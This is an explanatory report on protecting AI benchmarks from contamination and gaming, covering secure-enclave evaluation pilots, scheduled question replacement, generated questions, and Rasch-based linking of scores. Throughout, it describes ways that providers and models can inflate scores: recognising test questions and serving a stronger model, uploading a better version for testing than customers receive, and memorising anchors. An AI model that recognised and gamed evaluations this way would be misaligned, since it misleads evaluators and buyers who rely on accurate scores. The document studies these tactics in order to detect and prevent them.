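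Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, for instance, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

The measure also exaggerates how many benchmarks are saturated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root when calculating the standard error, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. A test with 1,000 questions then counts as if it had about 32. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the top five models were 3.9 points apart. Akhtar and colleagues calculate a standard error of 7.6 points and a saturation of 0.77, which they class as high. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.4 points and saturation would be close to zero. When they tried the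 ordinary formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed much less.

Even a larger study of this kind couldn't show whether private tests resist recognition, because tests also saturate when models get better at the subject. If every leading model becomes good at chemistry, they will all score near the top of a chemistry test that none of them has seen, and those scores will be accurate.

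Cheating can make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five models would all score 80% on a public test, but one provider recognises the questions and raises its model's score to 95%. The top scores are now 15 points apart, so the test appears to separate the models well. On a private test that the provider couldn't recognise, all five would score 80%, and the study would class that test as saturated even though it is more accurate.

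## Running hidden tests inside a secure enclave

Each time an evaluator runs a private test on a provider's endpoint, the provider receives the questions. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, through services whose terms let OpenAI learn from what users typed.

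The evaluator could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights, which are expensive to train and easy to copy. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in order to protect a benchmark, so it is usually the evaluator who gives up secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

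A trusted third party could hold both the model's weights and the test questions. NIST has announced a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in its sealed-off testbed, starting with image analysis. But a developer has to trust NIST with its model. A *secure enclave* aims to do the same job with hardware. The operator of this protected computing environment can't read its contents, and outsiders can verify the software it runs.

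### How an enclave keeps both secrets

Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. One of them starts an enclave running this program. Both check that it is running the agreed program, then send in their encrypted balances. They learn only who is richer. In an AI evaluation, the developer sends in the weights, the evaluator sends in the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

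The enclave's chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. A technician who runs the computer, or even removes its memory, finds only scrambled data. Large models also need a graphics chip, or GPU. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, which connects an enclave on the main processor to another on the GPU and encrypts everything that passes between them.

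The parties check the enclave through a process called *attestation*. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of each layer, from the firmware up to the application. It puts these hashes in a report, which it signs with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. Each party also sends a random number that the report has to include, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The parties encrypt their files with this key so that only the enclave they checked can open them.

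A hash is useful only if people know which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to be public and reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds it from the source code gets the same file and the same hash. One honest person can then expose a secret substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash.

Unlike the millionaires, who can read their whole program, an AI developer may not want to reveal the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading code. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each party hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. For example, a function that adds two tables of numbers can be on the list because it can't send anything over the network. A tool checks the hidden parts against the list, so the evaluator can approve code it hasn't fully read.

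### Two forerunners

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK institute now called UK AISI tried this with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes PySyft, the software that manages the approvals. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The trial therefore tested the procedure without putting real secrets at risk. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its data (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*).

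*TRUCE*, a platform from Microsoft Research India, lets a model's owner and a benchmark's owner choose to trust one of the two owners, a third party or an enclave, or to use cryptography that requires trust in none of these. Rajore and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 7B on a language test using an H100, an Nvidia GPU that supports enclaves. Each sample took 0.0530 seconds normally and 0.0535 seconds in the enclave, about 1% longer.

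### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such test in which both sides had real secrets. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI auditing nonprofit AVERI evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest Gemini 2.5 model. OpenMined supplied PySyft, and the benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied AVERI's questions.

The procedure has seven steps:

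1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers its questions and grading code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Both parties ask the enclave for its signed report and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a dummy model or dummy test for the other to practise on.
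5. Both upload their real files and code, with any secret code blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with proof that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them.

AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which were designed to elicit help with things such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

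AVERI's pilot is evidence about the method, but nobody published a safety score from it, so outsiders learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which describes AVERI's own pilot report, says that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free model access from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind.

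The pilot also fell short of its own design in three ways. Google couldn't rebuild its model's software entirely from open-source parts without a major engineering effort, so no one outside Google could inspect some of the code that ran or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders couldn't reproduce it exactly because each build uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

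In the pilot described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the secrecy of the test prompts depended partly on Google's good faith, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, verified the attestation and supplied code that nobody else could read. The paper's claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. There is no sign that Google abused its position, and the prompts were much better protected than on an ordinary endpoint, but a hospital or a regulator should know that the guarantee wasn't purely technical.

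### What it costs

Computing inside an enclave adds little to the cost of an ordinary test. Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B from a single H100, with and without the enclave:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without enclave | With enclave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% fewer |
| Wait for first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% longer |
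| Wait for first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% longer |

An evaluator usually sends many requests at once and cares about when the whole panel finishes, so the 2.9% slowdown matters most. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens for each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the panel would take about 35 minutes instead of 34. The pilot's report gives a similar figure, under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia and wasn't measured on Gemini.

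Some kinds of testing have a higher overhead. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave computing, reports that the organisation Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33–38% for interpretability work, in which auditors study a model's internal signals as well as its answers. Such work probably moves much more data between the GPU and the main processor, and the enclave has to encrypt all of it.

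Enclaves without a GPU are far more expensive. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. By their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, which is 2.2 times the cost on the same processors without an enclave and about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU. The paper also reports that ordinary processors cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure leaves out the enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from using slow processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary computing. Cai and colleagues' measurements suggest that even this estimate is too high.

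People's time is a bigger constraint than computing. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Larger models will also add technical work, because the pilot used one GPU and the biggest models need many. The report on the 2024 trial warns that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about a model.

### What the enclave proves

In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave produces a certificate that binds the result to everything that went into it:

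$$\text{certificate} = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(\text{software}),\ H(\text{weights}),\ H(\text{questions}),\ \text{score}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash, which identifies a file without revealing it. If the hardware is sound, the certificate proves that this software ran these questions on these weights and got this score. The provider couldn't have swapped the model halfway through or returned stored answers from outside. The evaluator can also prove, without publishing the questions, that it gave every competitor the same ones. Readers still have to trust that the questions are good.

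The enclave also keeps questions secret after their first use. If it works as designed, the provider has no copy to add to its table of known questions, so the evaluator can use the panel again next year.

The provider always knows that a test is taking place, because it has to upload a model and approve the code, so it can choose which model to upload. Suppose it sends the enclave a version that scores 85%, while its customers get a compressed version with less reasoning time that would score 79%. The certificate for the 85% would be genuine, but the score would overstate the performance customers get by six points. This can also happen without an enclave, as when Meta submitted a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one it released.

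The recognised share $r$ in the formula for inflation from recognised items, $r(a-b)$, is effectively 1 in an enclave, because the provider knows that everything sent there belongs to a test, even though it can't read any of the items. An enclave therefore keeps questions secret much better than an anonymous account does, but is worse at showing what customers get.

It also doesn't stop the model from recognising the test, since the model still has to read the questions.

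An enclave by itself also doesn't stop a provider from testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave publish every result in a public log, which would make such selection visible.

### Matching the tested model to the public one

None of the pilot's seven steps checks that the uploaded weights are the ones customers use. Beers and Toner had already written that future systems could add protection against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one.

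The first requirement is a published hash of the model's weights. The second is that the provider also serves the public from enclaves. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a customer's enclave first fetches the test certificate from the public log. The provider then loads its model, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down the process if the hash doesn't match the one in the certificate. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its test score. The customer's software can check this statement automatically, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

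The customer's software has to reject any answer that comes without a valid statement. Otherwise the provider could put a router in front of the enclave and send some requests to a cheaper model elsewhere.

Matching weights aren't enough either, so the certificate also has to cover settings such as reasoning time, the system prompt and filters. Compression creates a different problem, because even a harmless change to the weights produces a completely different hash. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by having an enclave compress the model and certify that the new version came from the old one. A provider could then have the compressed copy tested and serve the full model, but the two may score differently, so a buyer needs a score for the exact version on sale. In the researchers' prototype, the compressed copy got 51.4% on MMLU and the full version 58.9%, although part of that difference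 came from a shorter context, the amount of text the model could process at once.

Some hosts already serve open models from enclaves. Phala's *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* describes such a system for DeepSeek R1. Open models are the easy case because anyone can download the official weights and compute the fingerprint. The large developers would have to change much more, because they update their models often and run them on different kinds of chips, some of which may not support enclaves. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's own AI chips didn't support enclaves in October 2025.

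In the meantime, the evaluator could run a cheaper, partial check by also sending the model a few hundred ordinary-looking prompts while it is in the enclave and keeping the replies. It could then send the same prompts to the public endpoint from an anonymous account and use a statistical test to check whether both sets of replies came from the same model. The enclave would supply the trusted copy that outsiders normally lack for closed models, though the test would probably still miss mild compression.

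### Whom everyone still has to trust

An enclave reduces the number of parties that could cheat, but some remain. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because it certifies the keys and wrote the lowest layers of software, which outsiders can't inspect. If those keys leak, an attacker can forge an attestation report. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by observing a chip's behaviour from outside or by giving it false information about where data sits in memory. Attestation helps with known flaws, because an evaluator can refuse any chip that runs outdated firmware.

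In principle, the cloud operator would need the manufacturer's help to break into the enclave, so it matters that Google verified the attestation in its own pilot. Using an independent verifier or another company's cloud would remove one of Google's roles with little extra effort.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' enclaves. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. If each of $k$ platforms has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being broken, then

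$$\Pr(\text{all certificates forged}) = \varepsilon^k, \qquad \Pr(\text{some platform leaks}) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If three platforms each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is only about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one is rises to about 14%. Because one compromised platform could be enough to leak the questions, an evaluator who spent a year writing them might prefer to use one good platform.

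A *zero-knowledge proof* could remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider would prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe this as orders of magnitude slower than their approach. The provider could also prove that customers and testers got the same weights, but the questions wouldn't stay hidden, because the provider would have to read each one to compute the answer.

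Another technique, secure multi-party computation, does hide the questions. The two sides exchange encrypted data throughout the calculation, so neither sees the other's secrets. Rajore and colleagues measured 12.27 seconds per sample for Llama 2 7B, about 230 times as long as in the enclave. At that speed, their test of 5,153 samples would take more than 17 hours, compared with less than five minutes in an enclave. The two computers would also exchange about 199,000 gigabytes.

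## Replacing questions on a schedule

Most evaluators can't put a leading model in an enclave, so their private questions still reach the provider in readable form. They can instead replace the questions before a provider knows too many of them. How well this works depends on how many questions they replace each time and on whether the new ones still look like a test.

### How much to replace

Suppose an evaluator replaces a randomly chosen share $q$ of a panel before each round of testing. Each round exposes any question that was still secret with probability $p$, and the provider can recognise an exposed question from then on. If the provider doesn't know a share $c$ of the questions in one round, the share it doesn't know in the next round is

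$$c' = q + (1-q)(1-p)\,c$$

The $q$ stands for the new questions. An old question is still unknown only if it was unknown before, stayed in the panel and escaped exposure. After many rounds $c$ stops changing, and setting $c' = c$ gives the share that the provider can recognise:

$$1 - c = 1 - \frac{q}{1-(1-q)(1-p)}$$

The table also shows what happens if the evaluator always retires the oldest questions, which have had the most chances to leak.

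| Share replaced each round | $p = 0.3$, replaced at random | $p = 0.3$, oldest replaced first | Every use exposes a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 60% | 51% | 83% |
| One quarter | 47% | 37% | 75% |
| One half | 23% | 15% | 50% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Recognition inflates a score in proportion to the share of recognised items. With $p = 0.3$, randomly replacing half the panel instead of a quarter would therefore roughly halve the inflation.

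The value 0.3 is only an illustration. Talwar notes that a hidden test can leak through intrusions or repeated use, so $p$ is probably above zero, but it will differ between providers. The formula also assumes that questions leak independently, when a provider more likely logs either all of them or none. A provider that logs everything can still recognise 75% of the panel after a quarter is replaced, while one that logs nothing recognises none. An evaluator that can't tell which providers keep logs should plan for the figures in the last column.

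Using the questions more often also raises the share a provider can recognise. If the evaluator tests two of a provider's models in each round instead of one, the chance of exposure per round rises from 30% to 51% (1 − 0.7²), and the recognisable share with a quarter of the questions replaced rises from 47% to 60%. The formula covers only recognition of particular questions. A provider that recognises the style of a panel can recognise all of it, however many questions are new.

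### Material newer than the model

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and records the date of each contest. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, evaluators can use these dates to test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended or after its release.

There is some evidence that replacing old questions matters. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models did far worse on problems from Codeforces, a contest site, if the problems appeared after the models' training data ended. On earlier problems, success was closely correlated with how often a problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Memorisation probably caused much of the drop. Later problems may also have been harder, but that wouldn't explain the correlation with GitHub, which could arise partly because people post easier problems more often.

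White and colleagues' benchmark, LiveBench, has 18 tasks, many of which use recent mathematics competitions, abstracts of new papers, news articles or film synopses. They planned to replace a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole benchmark would change in about six months. New questions stay private for one month, and then anyone can download them.

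At any time, five-sixths of LiveBench's questions are public, which is the 83% in the table. The schedule works well against contamination, because a model that finished training in March can't have memorised questions written in May. It does little against conditional serving, because a provider can add the public questions to a lookup table the day they appear, and it receives the remaining sixth as soon as someone tests one of its models.

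A provider could still recognize a test after its questions are replaced. One LiveBench task takes the abstract of a new paper, inserts spelling mistakes and asks the model to correct them. The abstract changes, but the published example begins "Please output this exact text, with no changes at all", which a provider could find with a text search. Other prompts ask for the answer between double asterisks, which is also a clue.

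LiveBench is fairly cheap to run. White and colleagues keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard and expected to give each one about 200 questions a month, for a total of up to about 10,000 answers. Medical questions cost more because doctors have to check them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) plan to renew LiveClin, a medical test set, twice a year from newly published case reports. They started with 2,150 reports from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 model turned each report into a short series of ten-option questions that follow a patient from arrival to long-term care, and another copy of o3 criticised the drafts. An AI judge and then 239 doctors removed any series with a possible flaw.

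The doctors' 1,772 hours of work cost $42,304, or about $23 for each of the 1,822 series that passed. This excludes the researchers' time and the cost of running the AI models. The final panel uses 1,407 of those series, with 6,605 questions.

Having o3 write the questions also exposed them, because whoever hosted o3 received every question and the case report containing its answer before the test began. A ten-option question about a patient is also easy to recognise as a test, since doctors who ask a model for advice don't usually give it ten answers to choose from.

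GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when they dated from before its training data ended, and scored nearly 10 points lower on newer cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to memorised cases and outdated medical knowledge, but this comparison can't separate the two, so the drop doesn't measure contamination alone.

### Newly written private questions

Esoteric programming languages are deliberately awkward, and hardly anyone uses them for real work. In Whitespace, for example, programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models to solve them in five such languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages.

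Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have little commercial reason to train models on these languages. They expect this protection to weaken as models grow, so they committed themselves to a schedule:

- On 1 November 2026, and every six months after that, they start a refresh with at least 40 new private problems, all written after the refresh date.
- They may add another language, such as Malbolge, and make the previous newest one public.
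- They run every model on the leaderboard again, on the public and private problems together and with the same harness.
- They publish each model's overall accuracy and its types of error, but never which private problems it solved.
- They add the new results, with dates, to the old ones instead of overwriting them.

Withholding the results for individual problems makes it much harder for a developer to work out the answers from its scores. Because each private set is newly written, no provider has seen the problems before the first test. But Sharma and Chopra reach the models through OpenRouter, so OpenRouter and the providers receive the problems during that test. A model released three months later would face problems that its provider may have stored.

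The combined score is a weakness too. With 80 public and 40 private problems, two-thirds of the panel is public even on the day of the refresh. A model that solved 30% of the public problems and 15% of the private ones would score 25%, and readers couldn't see the gap from that score alone. Outsiders could run the public problems themselves and work out the private score, but it would be simpler for Sharma and Chopra to publish the two percentages separately, which would reveal very little about the answers.

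The languages also make the test easy to recognise. Few customers want a program in Whitespace, and the harness includes the language's documentation in every prompt. A provider could use either clue to recognise even a brand-new problem and give it more computing power. EsoLang-Bench is therefore much better protected against memorised answers than against conditional serving.

Each refresh takes a lot of work because someone has to write and check a solution to each new problem in every language. Sharma and Chopra say this is the main reason the panel is small. Forty problems in five languages need 200 solutions every six months. If they repeat all five prompting methods, each model has to make 120 × 5 × 5 = 3,000 attempts, compared with 2,000 for the original panel.

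Unfamiliar tasks can separate models that score about the same elsewhere. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) finds that the scores of six coding agents differ far more on EsoLang-Bench than on the average of three mainstream coding benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench. The difference isn't evidence that anyone gamed the mainstream benchmarks, since agents that are all good at Python will get similar scores on Python problems.

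### Questions written by a program

Programs can write some kinds of questions. LiveBench's Zebra Puzzles describe people standing in a line, each with attributes such as a nationality, a hobby and a food. The model has to use clues to deduce, for example, the Thai person's hobby. A program chooses the details and works out the answer. An evaluator could generate new puzzles for every run at almost no cost, so even a provider that had stored every old puzzle would find no exact match.

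The generator must be able to produce enough different puzzles. With three people and three attributes, there are only 6³ = 216 ways to arrange the answers. With five of each, there are 120⁵, or about 25 billion.

But a developer doesn't need to memorise the puzzles if it can learn how they are generated. It could build a similar generator, train its model on a million zebra puzzles and raise the score without improving the model's reasoning much elsewhere. New puzzles from the same generator wouldn't reveal this overfitting, so an evaluator would need a different type of puzzle that requires similar reasoning.

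Generated questions are also easy to recognise. Writing a few more templates may not help much, since the simple classifier that Lu and colleagues trained also recognised tasks from templates it hadn't seen.

Some questions are easy to generate but hard to answer, so the evaluator has no answer key. Talwar shows that for certain problems the evaluator can still learn something from new questions by using known relations between their answers. Suppose 37 × 24 = 888 is a published question that a model may have memorised. The evaluator can ask for 52 × 24 and 15 × 24 instead and subtract the second answer from the first. If the result isn't 888, at least one of the answers is wrong. Repeating this with other random numbers tests whether the model can multiply. Most questions about chemistry or law lack this kind of structure.

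### A large hidden bank

An evaluator can also write a large bank of questions once and draw a different random selection for each round. Suppose the bank holds 2,000 questions, each round uses 200, and each use exposes a question with probability 0.3. Any given question then has a 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% chance of becoming known in each round, so after $k$ rounds the provider can recognise a share

$$1 - 0.97^k$$

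That is 26% after ten rounds and 46% after twenty. If every use exposes a question, it is 65% after ten rounds and 88% after twenty.

Replacing half of a 200-question panel each time would need about as many questions as the bank over twenty rounds, 200 + 19 × 100 = 2,100. With $p = 0.3$, the provider would recognise an average of about 21% of the questions with this method and 24% with the bank. The share recognised would start at zero and rise steadily with the bank, but stay at around 23% with the renewed panel.

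A bank lets the evaluator check all the questions together and balance their difficulty before the first test, without a deadline every few months. But one break-in could expose all 2,000 questions, including the unused ones. The selections also share a style, so a provider that has seen a few rounds may recognise the next one.

### When the model can search the web

Questions based on recent material are weak tests if the model can search the web, because the source often contains the answer. LiveClin uses open-access case reports, and a model doing LiveBench's spelling task could find the original abstract without the mistakes. Models may look up answers to these questions more often than they did on BrowseComp, since finding a recent abstract is far easier than finding and decrypting a benchmark's answer key.

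The obvious remedy is to turn off web access, as *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does, and give the model a fixed set of files instead. In one task, the model reads about papers from 2021 to 2024 and their citation counts, then predicts which of four papers from 2025 will have the most citations. A program creates the questions from public records, so Ye and colleagues could produce more than 30,000 without having experts label each one. But the citation counts date from October 2025, and a model trained later may have seen them, so even these prediction questions need regular replacement.

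Evaluators can avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, 2026) did this with a live tournament. Before a match, nobody can look up the result, store it or train a model on it. A provider could still recognise the request and let the model think for longer. Each question also works only once, because the result is public after the match. Forecasts measure a narrow skill, so a hospital couldn't use them to choose a model for reading case notes.

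### Mistakes in new questions

Regular deadlines leave less time to check questions. In June 2024, LiveBench removed one reasoning task because ambiguous handling of the answers had made the results misleading. In LiveClin, an AI judge rejected 223 of 2,092 question series, and doctors then rejected another 47. Without these checks, the benchmark would have included all 270, or 13% of the series. The true error rate was probably lower, because Wang and colleagues rejected anything that might be flawed. The figures don't show whether hurrying leads to more mistakes, though that seems likely.

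Mistakes in the answer keys can look like a change in the model. If 3% of the answers in the spring key are wrong and 8% in the autumn key, the score of a model that answers every question correctly will fall from 97% to 92%.

Publishing retired questions lets outsiders find such mistakes, but it also shows providers what the next set will look like. A small published sample could be enough to recognize new questions, as it was for the classifier that Lu and colleagues trained. That classifier struggled only when the test tasks were real bug reports hidden among similar ones. Making the questions resemble ordinary requests and publishing the old ones therefore seems better than relying on a secret style.

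### Do evaluators keep to their schedules?

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that constantly renewing a test takes significant effort, and LiveBench's record supports them. The conference version of its paper includes models from November 2024 but reports only two updates since the June launch, although updates were planned monthly. UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench*, a page in the UK government's library of AI tests, describes a question set that is completely replaced every six months. Yet according to SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench*, an undated summary, developers were still working on the software while the newest public questions dated from 25 November 2024. LiveBench may have newer private questions, but anyone who downloaded that public set was running a fixed test.

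As of 10 July 2026, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench was version 6, according to systems-analysis.ru. LiveCodeBench's date filter works only if new problems keep being added, because once a model's training data extends past the last contest in the collection, the filter leaves no problems to test it on.

EsoLang-Bench's first refresh was due on 1 November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. No announcement was easy to find by early December, but that is weak evidence that the deadline was missed. The policy requires the new problems to be written after the refresh date, so Sharma and Chopra may still have been writing them or running the models.

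A buyer shouldn't assume that a "live" benchmark is up to date until its maintainers publish evidence that they have refreshed its questions. The buyer can compare the date of the newest question with the model's training cutoff, and ask whether the provider had already received the questions in an earlier test.

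## Keeping scores comparable when the questions change

When an evaluator replaces questions in a panel, a model's score can rise because the model has improved or because the new questions are easier. Al-Lawati and colleagues object to constantly updated benchmarks partly because they leave no consistent baseline for tracking progress. Exam boards have the same problem every year, because no two exams are equally hard. They solve it by *linking*, which means placing scores from different versions of a test on one scale. Linking requires the versions to share something, usually some of the questions or some of the test-takers. But in an AI panel, the repeated questions are also the ones a provider has the most chances to recognise.

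### How difficulty changes a score

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a right answer, and the left-hand side is called the log-odds. A model that gets 70% right has odds of 7 to 3, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. If the next version of the panel is 0.4 units harder and the model's ability hasn't changed, its log-odds fall to 0.45 and its score drops nine points to 61%.

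A stronger or weaker model would lose a different number of percentage points, but in log-odds the change costs every model 0.4.

Real panels mix easy and hard questions, so software estimates each question's difficulty separately. Treating all the questions in a version as equally hard is a rough approximation that shortens the arithmetic.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Each version analysed on its own therefore has an arbitrary zero point. To link two versions, an evaluator has to find how far apart their zero points are.

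### Linking through shared questions

Suppose a panel has 200 questions, and the evaluator keeps 40 of them from spring to autumn as anchors. Ten models take each version, though not necessarily the same ten. The evaluator can then link the versions in four steps:

1. Analyse the spring results alone, with the average ability of the spring models set to zero. The anchors have an average difficulty of −0.2.
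2. Analyse the autumn results in the same way. The autumn models are stronger, so the same anchors now have an average difficulty of −0.9.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first: −0.2 − (−0.9) = 0.7. The anchors haven't changed, so this must be the distance between the two zero points.
4. Add 0.7 to every autumn ability and difficulty, including the difficulties of the new questions.

All the results are now on the spring scale. With 40 anchors and ten models per version, the shift has a standard error of about 0.15 units, or three percentage points for a model that scores near 70%. The true error is probably larger, because this figure assumes that models make mistakes independently, but related models often fail on the same questions.

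The other method is to give both versions to the same test-takers. If an unchanged model gets 70% on the old questions and 61% on the new ones, the new ones are 0.4 units harder. Exam boards can't use this method freely, because pupils get tired and learn from the first paper. It suits language models better, because their weights stay the same however many questions they answer.

### What happens when the anchors leak

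Suppose a provider logged the 40 anchors in spring. By autumn its model is no better at chemistry, but it gets 85% of the anchors right instead of 70%. The model may have memorised them, or the provider may recognise them and allow more reasoning time. Either way, its log-odds have risen from 0.85 to 1.73, and an evaluator who relies on the anchors will credit the model with a gain of 0.89 units.

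The model still gets 70% of the new questions right, because they are as hard as the old ones. But the evaluator believes the model has improved, and so concludes that the new questions are 0.89 units harder. The evaluator then converts the model's 70% to 85% on the spring scale, which is 15 points too high.

A leak at one provider can also distort every other provider's results. If the evaluator averages over ten models and only one has learned the anchors, the link is off by a tenth of 0.89, or about 0.09 units. All ten models then appear to have gained about two points since spring. The autumn ranking is unaffected if the evaluator calculates it from the new questions alone, but the trend from spring to autumn is wrong.

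### Checking the anchors

Exam boards check whether individual questions have become easier. Truong and colleagues report that SAT specialists monitor how questions perform and whether results stay consistent from one sitting to the next. This works well when thousands of pupils answer each question. With only ten models, the change in a single question's estimated difficulty has a standard error of about one unit, so even a leak that made a question 0.89 units easier would be indistinguishable from random variation.

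An AI evaluator can instead compare sets of anchors that it has sent to providers different numbers of times. One set of 40 might go to providers in every round, while another 40 have gone to them only once. Each set gives an estimate of the shift, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.2 units. The often-used set has almost certainly leaked if it shows 0.89 units more improvement than the other, but a leak of 0.3 units could easily go unnoticed.

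The evaluator should stop using suspect anchors and publish the link both with and without them. But an anchor can also become easier because models have improved at the subject. If developers have worked hard on organic chemistry, those questions will become easier relative to the other anchors, and removing them would hide real progress. It is safer to set the threshold for removing an anchor before seeing the results.

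None of this helps if every anchor has leaked to the same extent, because the sets will give matching results. The evaluator then needs other evidence about whether the new questions are harder.

### Using frozen models as anchors

A few open-weight models can provide that evidence. The evaluator downloads them, keeps the weights and software unchanged, and runs them on its own machines for every new version of the test. No provider can see those requests or treat them differently, and a frozen model can't learn questions that leak later. In the example above, a frozen model would have scored the same on the spring and autumn questions, which would have shown the evaluator that the new questions weren't 0.89 units harder.

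The reference models must not have seen the old questions in training either. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which could recite most of two public benchmarks, would be a bad choice for a panel that started with those questions. Its score would drop when the questions changed, so the new version would look harder than it was, and every other model would get credit for an improvement it hadn't made.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

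The best-known AI scale of this kind links whole benchmarks through models tested on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five researchers work there. Epoch AI now publishes a continuously updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

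The formula adds one feature to the Rasch model:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a percentage. The slope $\alpha_b$ is new and determines how quickly scores rise with capability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

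A scale like this needs a zero point and a unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's margin of error measures the uncertainty in its position relative to these two. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief*.

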